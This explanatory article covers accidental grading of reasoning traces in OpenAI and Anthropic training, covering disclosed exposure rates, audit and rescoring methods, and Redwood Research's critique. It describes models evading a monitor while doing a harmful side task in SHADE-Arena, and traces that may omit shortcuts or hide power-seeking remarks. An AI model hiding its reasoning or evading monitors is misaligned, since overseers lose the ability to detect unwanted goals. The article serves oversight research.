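A developer can decide to keep reasoning out of the reward and still grade it by mistake. Suppose a training system stores each rollout as one record, with the task, the reasoning trace, any actions and the final answer. The code for each kind of task has to remove the trace before it sends the record to a grader. If one team forgets this step, training carries on normally and the scores look plausible, so the fault can last through several models.

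### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI built a system to detect this fault automatically and used it to scan its past training runs. In May 2026, it disclosed that language models used as graders had been able to read the traces during part of the training of some recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts. OpenAI shared an early draft of its findings with outside researchers, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* gives their assessment of the evidence.

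Anthropic had already disclosed a larger accident in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April. A technical error gave the reward code access to the reasoning traces in about 8% of the reinforcement learning rollouts for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. In some cases the code passed the traces to preference models, which are graders trained on judgments of which response is better. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

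Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 had disclosed a separate, much smaller error in the model but had not reported the larger one. The disclosed error affected less than 0.01% of rollouts, mostly late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a subject related to misuse.

The larger error also affected Claude Opus 4.7, according to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card. In August, Anthropic gave an estimate for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the investment platform Webull reported in a news summary.

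| Model | Share of rollouts with the trace exposed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | Less than 0.01% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% |

These figures count the rollouts in which the trace *could* have affected the reward. They don't measure how much it did.

### Searching what the grader received

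A written policy is weak evidence that nobody graded the reasoning. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Opus 4.5 clarifying that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. Opus 4.5 is on thezvi's list of models with the later error, but Anthropic's April update does not list it.

Inspecting exactly what each grader received is more reliable. A developer can take a saved rollout, insert a random string into the trace, run the reward code and search for the string in the grader's input. Searching for ordinary phrases from the trace works less well, because a model often repeats parts of its reasoning in its answer.

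The string won't turn up if the code summarises the trace before passing it on. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests changing only the trace and checking whether the reward changes, which can catch this too. Some graders give slightly different scores each time, so the change in reward has to be larger than this normal variation.

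How many rollouts does a developer have to inspect? If a share $q$ of them is exposed, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of $n$ is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| Share exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

Redwood Research argues that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have caught the 8% error, provided the auditor knew that graders were not supposed to have the traces. The smaller error in Opus 4.6 would have been much harder to find this way. But both errors affected only particular kinds of task. If a fault exposes every rollout in a group of tasks, one sample from each group is enough to find it, however small the group's share of training.

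A search of the reward code alone can miss filters on the training data, which can shape a model's reasoning much as a penalty does. Anthropic also reports that it used filters with access to the traces to select some of the examples that Mythos Preview learned to imitate.

### Rescoring the same rollouts with the trace hidden

A grader may have had access to the traces and ignored them. To check, a developer can have the same grader score each saved rollout twice, with and without the trace. The rest of the rollout stays the same, so a consistent difference in the scores must come from the trace.

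Small changes to a grader's instructions can also change its scores, so the developer needs a baseline for comparing scores given with and without the trace. OpenAI got one by hiding the trace and comparing the grader's scores under different wordings of the instructions. Those scores agreed with each other about as often as scores given with the trace agreed with scores given without it.

This comparison rules out a large effect, but Redwood Research points out that it could miss a small one. If the two reworded graders disagreed on 3% of rollouts, which is plausible, the comparison might not detect an effect of the trace on 1% of rollouts. Scoring more rollouts would help only up to a point. If one rewording causes disagreement on 2.5% of rollouts and another on 3.5%, an extra 1% from the trace would be hard to tell apart from the effect of a different wording, even with a million rollouts.

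The review suggests a more informative measure. The developer scores each rollout with several wordings of the instructions, both with and without the trace, and compares the average difference with the standard deviation of the reward, $\sigma_R$. One way to write this is

$$e=\frac{1}{n\,\sigma_R}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar s_i^{\,\text{seen}}-\bar s_i^{\,\text{hidden}}\right|$$

where $\bar s_i^{\,\text{seen}}$ and $\bar s_i^{\,\text{hidden}}$ are rollout $i$'s average scores with and without the trace. Suppose the trace changes the score by one point out of ten in 1% of rollouts and makes no difference to the rest. If the standard deviation is two points, $e$ is 0.01 ÷ 2, or 0.005.

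Even with such a small average, the effect on a few rollouts can be large. For example, four attempts at the bakery's program might each have scored 8, but the grader takes a point off the fourth because its trace mentions a shortcut. GRPO turns scores of 8, 8, 8 and 7 into advantages of +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73, the same as if the fourth attempt had failed outright.

A developer might, for example, add revealing remarks to several hundred traces and rescore them with a correctness grader. This can expose a penalty on remarks too rare to affect the overall average, so the developer should check which scores changed as well as how many.

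### Testing the trained model

Rescoring measures how the grader responds to the traces, but even a weak response could change the policy over a long training run. OpenAI therefore also measured monitorability during the affected stages of training, using a score it had developed earlier. The score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI has since published datasets and code for its monitorability tests, but some tests rely on private or restricted data. It also added results to the system cards of several models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

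A constant score doesn't prove that the fault had no effect. If the rest of training would have made the traces more informative, the fault could have cancelled that improvement. The best way to check is to repeat the training without the fault. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI also ran smaller experiments to learn how much grading it takes to change a trace. Various amounts of reinforcement learning did not change the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood Research finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but warns that other properties could change much faster. It would like to see the experiments repeated with properties closer to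 its main concern, such as whether a model occasionally mentions an unwanted goal.

Anthropic writes that it doesn't know whether the accidental grading significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but that it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing. Some of its test results are consistent with that. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. In rollouts with long traces, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic had reported in February that Opus 4.6 gave away the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5.

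Accidental grading could have contributed to these changes, but so could a general improvement in the models' abilities. Without a comparison run, nobody can say how much each contributed.

Another of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model hides information in its choice of words or punctuation. Researchers trained one copy of Opus 4.6's base model on 11,000 of its maths traces and another copy on paraphrases of them. The two performed about equally well on competition problems, so the original wording probably contained little hidden information that mattered. But if a trace leaves out a shortcut, its paraphrase will too. The test therefore can't detect omissions, which are more likely than a secret code when a grader penalises what it reads.

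### How a tiny share of rollouts could matter

The main worry in Redwood Research's review is that a very rare kind of remark could disappear without affecting any of OpenAI's measurements. Suppose that 0.1% of the rollouts with the affected grader contain a statement that the model is seeking power, and that the grader lowers the score for those rollouts and no others. The share of all rollouts affected is then

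$$0.015\times0.001=0.000015=1.5\times10^{-5}$$

or 0.0015%. The review prints this as $1.5\times10^{-4}$, which is ten times too high. The printed figure would be right if the traces affected 1% of the grader's scores, as in a calculation in one of the review's footnotes.

Whether 15 rollouts in a million matter depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI keeps confidential for commercial reasons. The review guesses that the training might have involved ten trillion tokens. In that case, 150 million tokens would be affected, or 15,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each. In a run of only 100,000 rollouts, one or two would be affected.

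Published experiments on how quickly training damages monitorability are much smaller than the training of a leading model. The review argues that even a tiny fraction of OpenAI's run could contain more reinforcement learning than almost any of these experiments, and on a more capable model. This argument assumes that weak pressure on many rollouts has the same effect as strong pressure on proportionately fewer. The reviewers expect this to hold for simple policy gradients with small updates, and know of no strong evidence against it. Correcting the slip makes the estimated amount of affected training ten times smaller, which weakens the argument but does not refute it, because the size of the run is also a guess.

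There are reasons to doubt the scenario. Reflection's equation for how behaviours grow implies that training changes very rare behaviours slowly. If one trace in a thousand had mentioned a plan to gain power, OpenAI's staff might also have noticed, either themselves or through the models they use to look for anomalies. Staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

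If it did happen, the monitorability score could easily fail to reveal it. A test with 1,000 traces would contain about one such remark before training and none afterwards. The other 999 traces would be as informative as before, so the score would hardly change.

The model might also still be easy to monitor for harmful actions, since its trace would probably reveal an attempt about as well as before. But its traces would be less useful for finding out whether it has unwanted goals before it acts on them. The review estimates a chance of about 3% that the accident suppressed remarks of this kind. If it did, developers could have missed evidence of misalignment, and later models trained on this one's outputs could have inherited the problem.

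### What the two sides concluded

OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the grading would otherwise have raised about deploying the models. That figure is a judgment about risk, not the probability that the traces are undamaged.

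How strong the case is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer found it very reasonable if the missing details support OpenAI's conclusion, and somewhat weaker if the reader ignores claims made without published evidence. The reviewer called it "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects OpenAI of choosing what to publish to look good. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication.

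Other parts of training may have done more damage than the accidental grading. OpenAI sometimes trains models to imitate the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model can inherit uninformative reasoning even if no grader reads the new model's traces. Rewards on the output could also spill over into the reasoning and have a larger effect. The review therefore warns activists and company staff against putting too much effort into accidental grading alone.

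Anthropic's models can also inherit problems from earlier models. Anthropic explains that Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. The earliest of these had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Fixing the reward code for a new model would not remove a habit it had already learned by imitation.

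### Criticism of Anthropic's processes

Redwood Research was much more critical of the way Anthropic had let the fault recur. It counted three incidents. The first concerned Claude Opus 4, whose traces were exposed to grading, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. The other two were the small and large errors in Opus 4.6. Redwood argued that after finding the small error, Anthropic should have changed its development process to prevent another.

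It estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that one person would have needed a couple of weeks to build a process to catch most such faults before training. These estimates come from outsiders, who suspected that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. They described this account of what went wrong as wild speculation.

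The criticism was mainly about what the accident implied for the future. If a company can't reliably keep traces out of the reward, it may also fail to keep its safety tests out of training, which would make their results misleading. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more likely as AI systems do more of the development work, and more dangerous as the models become more capable.

The same post also praises the company for disclosing the errors, and notes in its defense that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on reading traces, so protecting them had not been a top priority. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, thought that Claude models wrote out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models did, but that these accidents were not the main cause. He suspected that the models did not distinguish strongly between reasoning and output, so training on the output affected both.

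Redwood also congratulated OpenAI for apparently keeping reasoning traces out of the reward. OpenAI later found through its own scan that it had not fully kept them out. Outsiders had judged this partly by how openly OpenAI's models described their misconduct, which is a poor way to detect a fault that affects a small share of rollouts.

Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic's error could have done any harm. One commenter on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* argued that a model's reasoning would be irrelevant to a grader checking whether the model had completed an office task. Another replied that graders often have broader instructions about good conduct, and that even one instructed to judge only the task might penalise a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic's statement that preference models received some of the traces makes the second view more plausible,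 at least for those rollouts. Rescoring those rollouts with the traces hidden could settle the matter directly.

Anthropic had already conceded part of the criticism in its April update, writing that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models", although it did not think they posed significant safety risks at the time. Its August report set a target for new controls, which according to Webull aim to bring the share of exposed rollouts below 0.1%. That would be a large improvement on 2.7%, but a run of a billion rollouts could still include almost a million exposed ones.

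### Questions to ask when a developer says no harm was done

- *Did anyone inspect the graders' actual inputs?* The search should cover every group of tasks and any filters on the examples the model imitated.
- *How many rollouts were exposed, and when?* A percentage means little without the size of the run. Exposure near the end of training may matter more, because later training has less chance to undo its effects.
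- *How small an effect could the rescoring test have detected?* "No significant difference" could mean less than 1% of scores or less than 0.001%.
- *Which remarks did the developer test?* Traces can stay informative about arithmetic while admissions of cheating disappear.
- *Is there a comparison run without the fault?* If not, the developer should explain why a stable monitorability score is enough.
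- *Did later models learn from the affected model's traces?* If so, the investigation should include them.
- *Could an outsider check the answer?* Where the run's size or the tasks are confidential, an independent reviewer with access to them could confirm the calculation without publishing the details.
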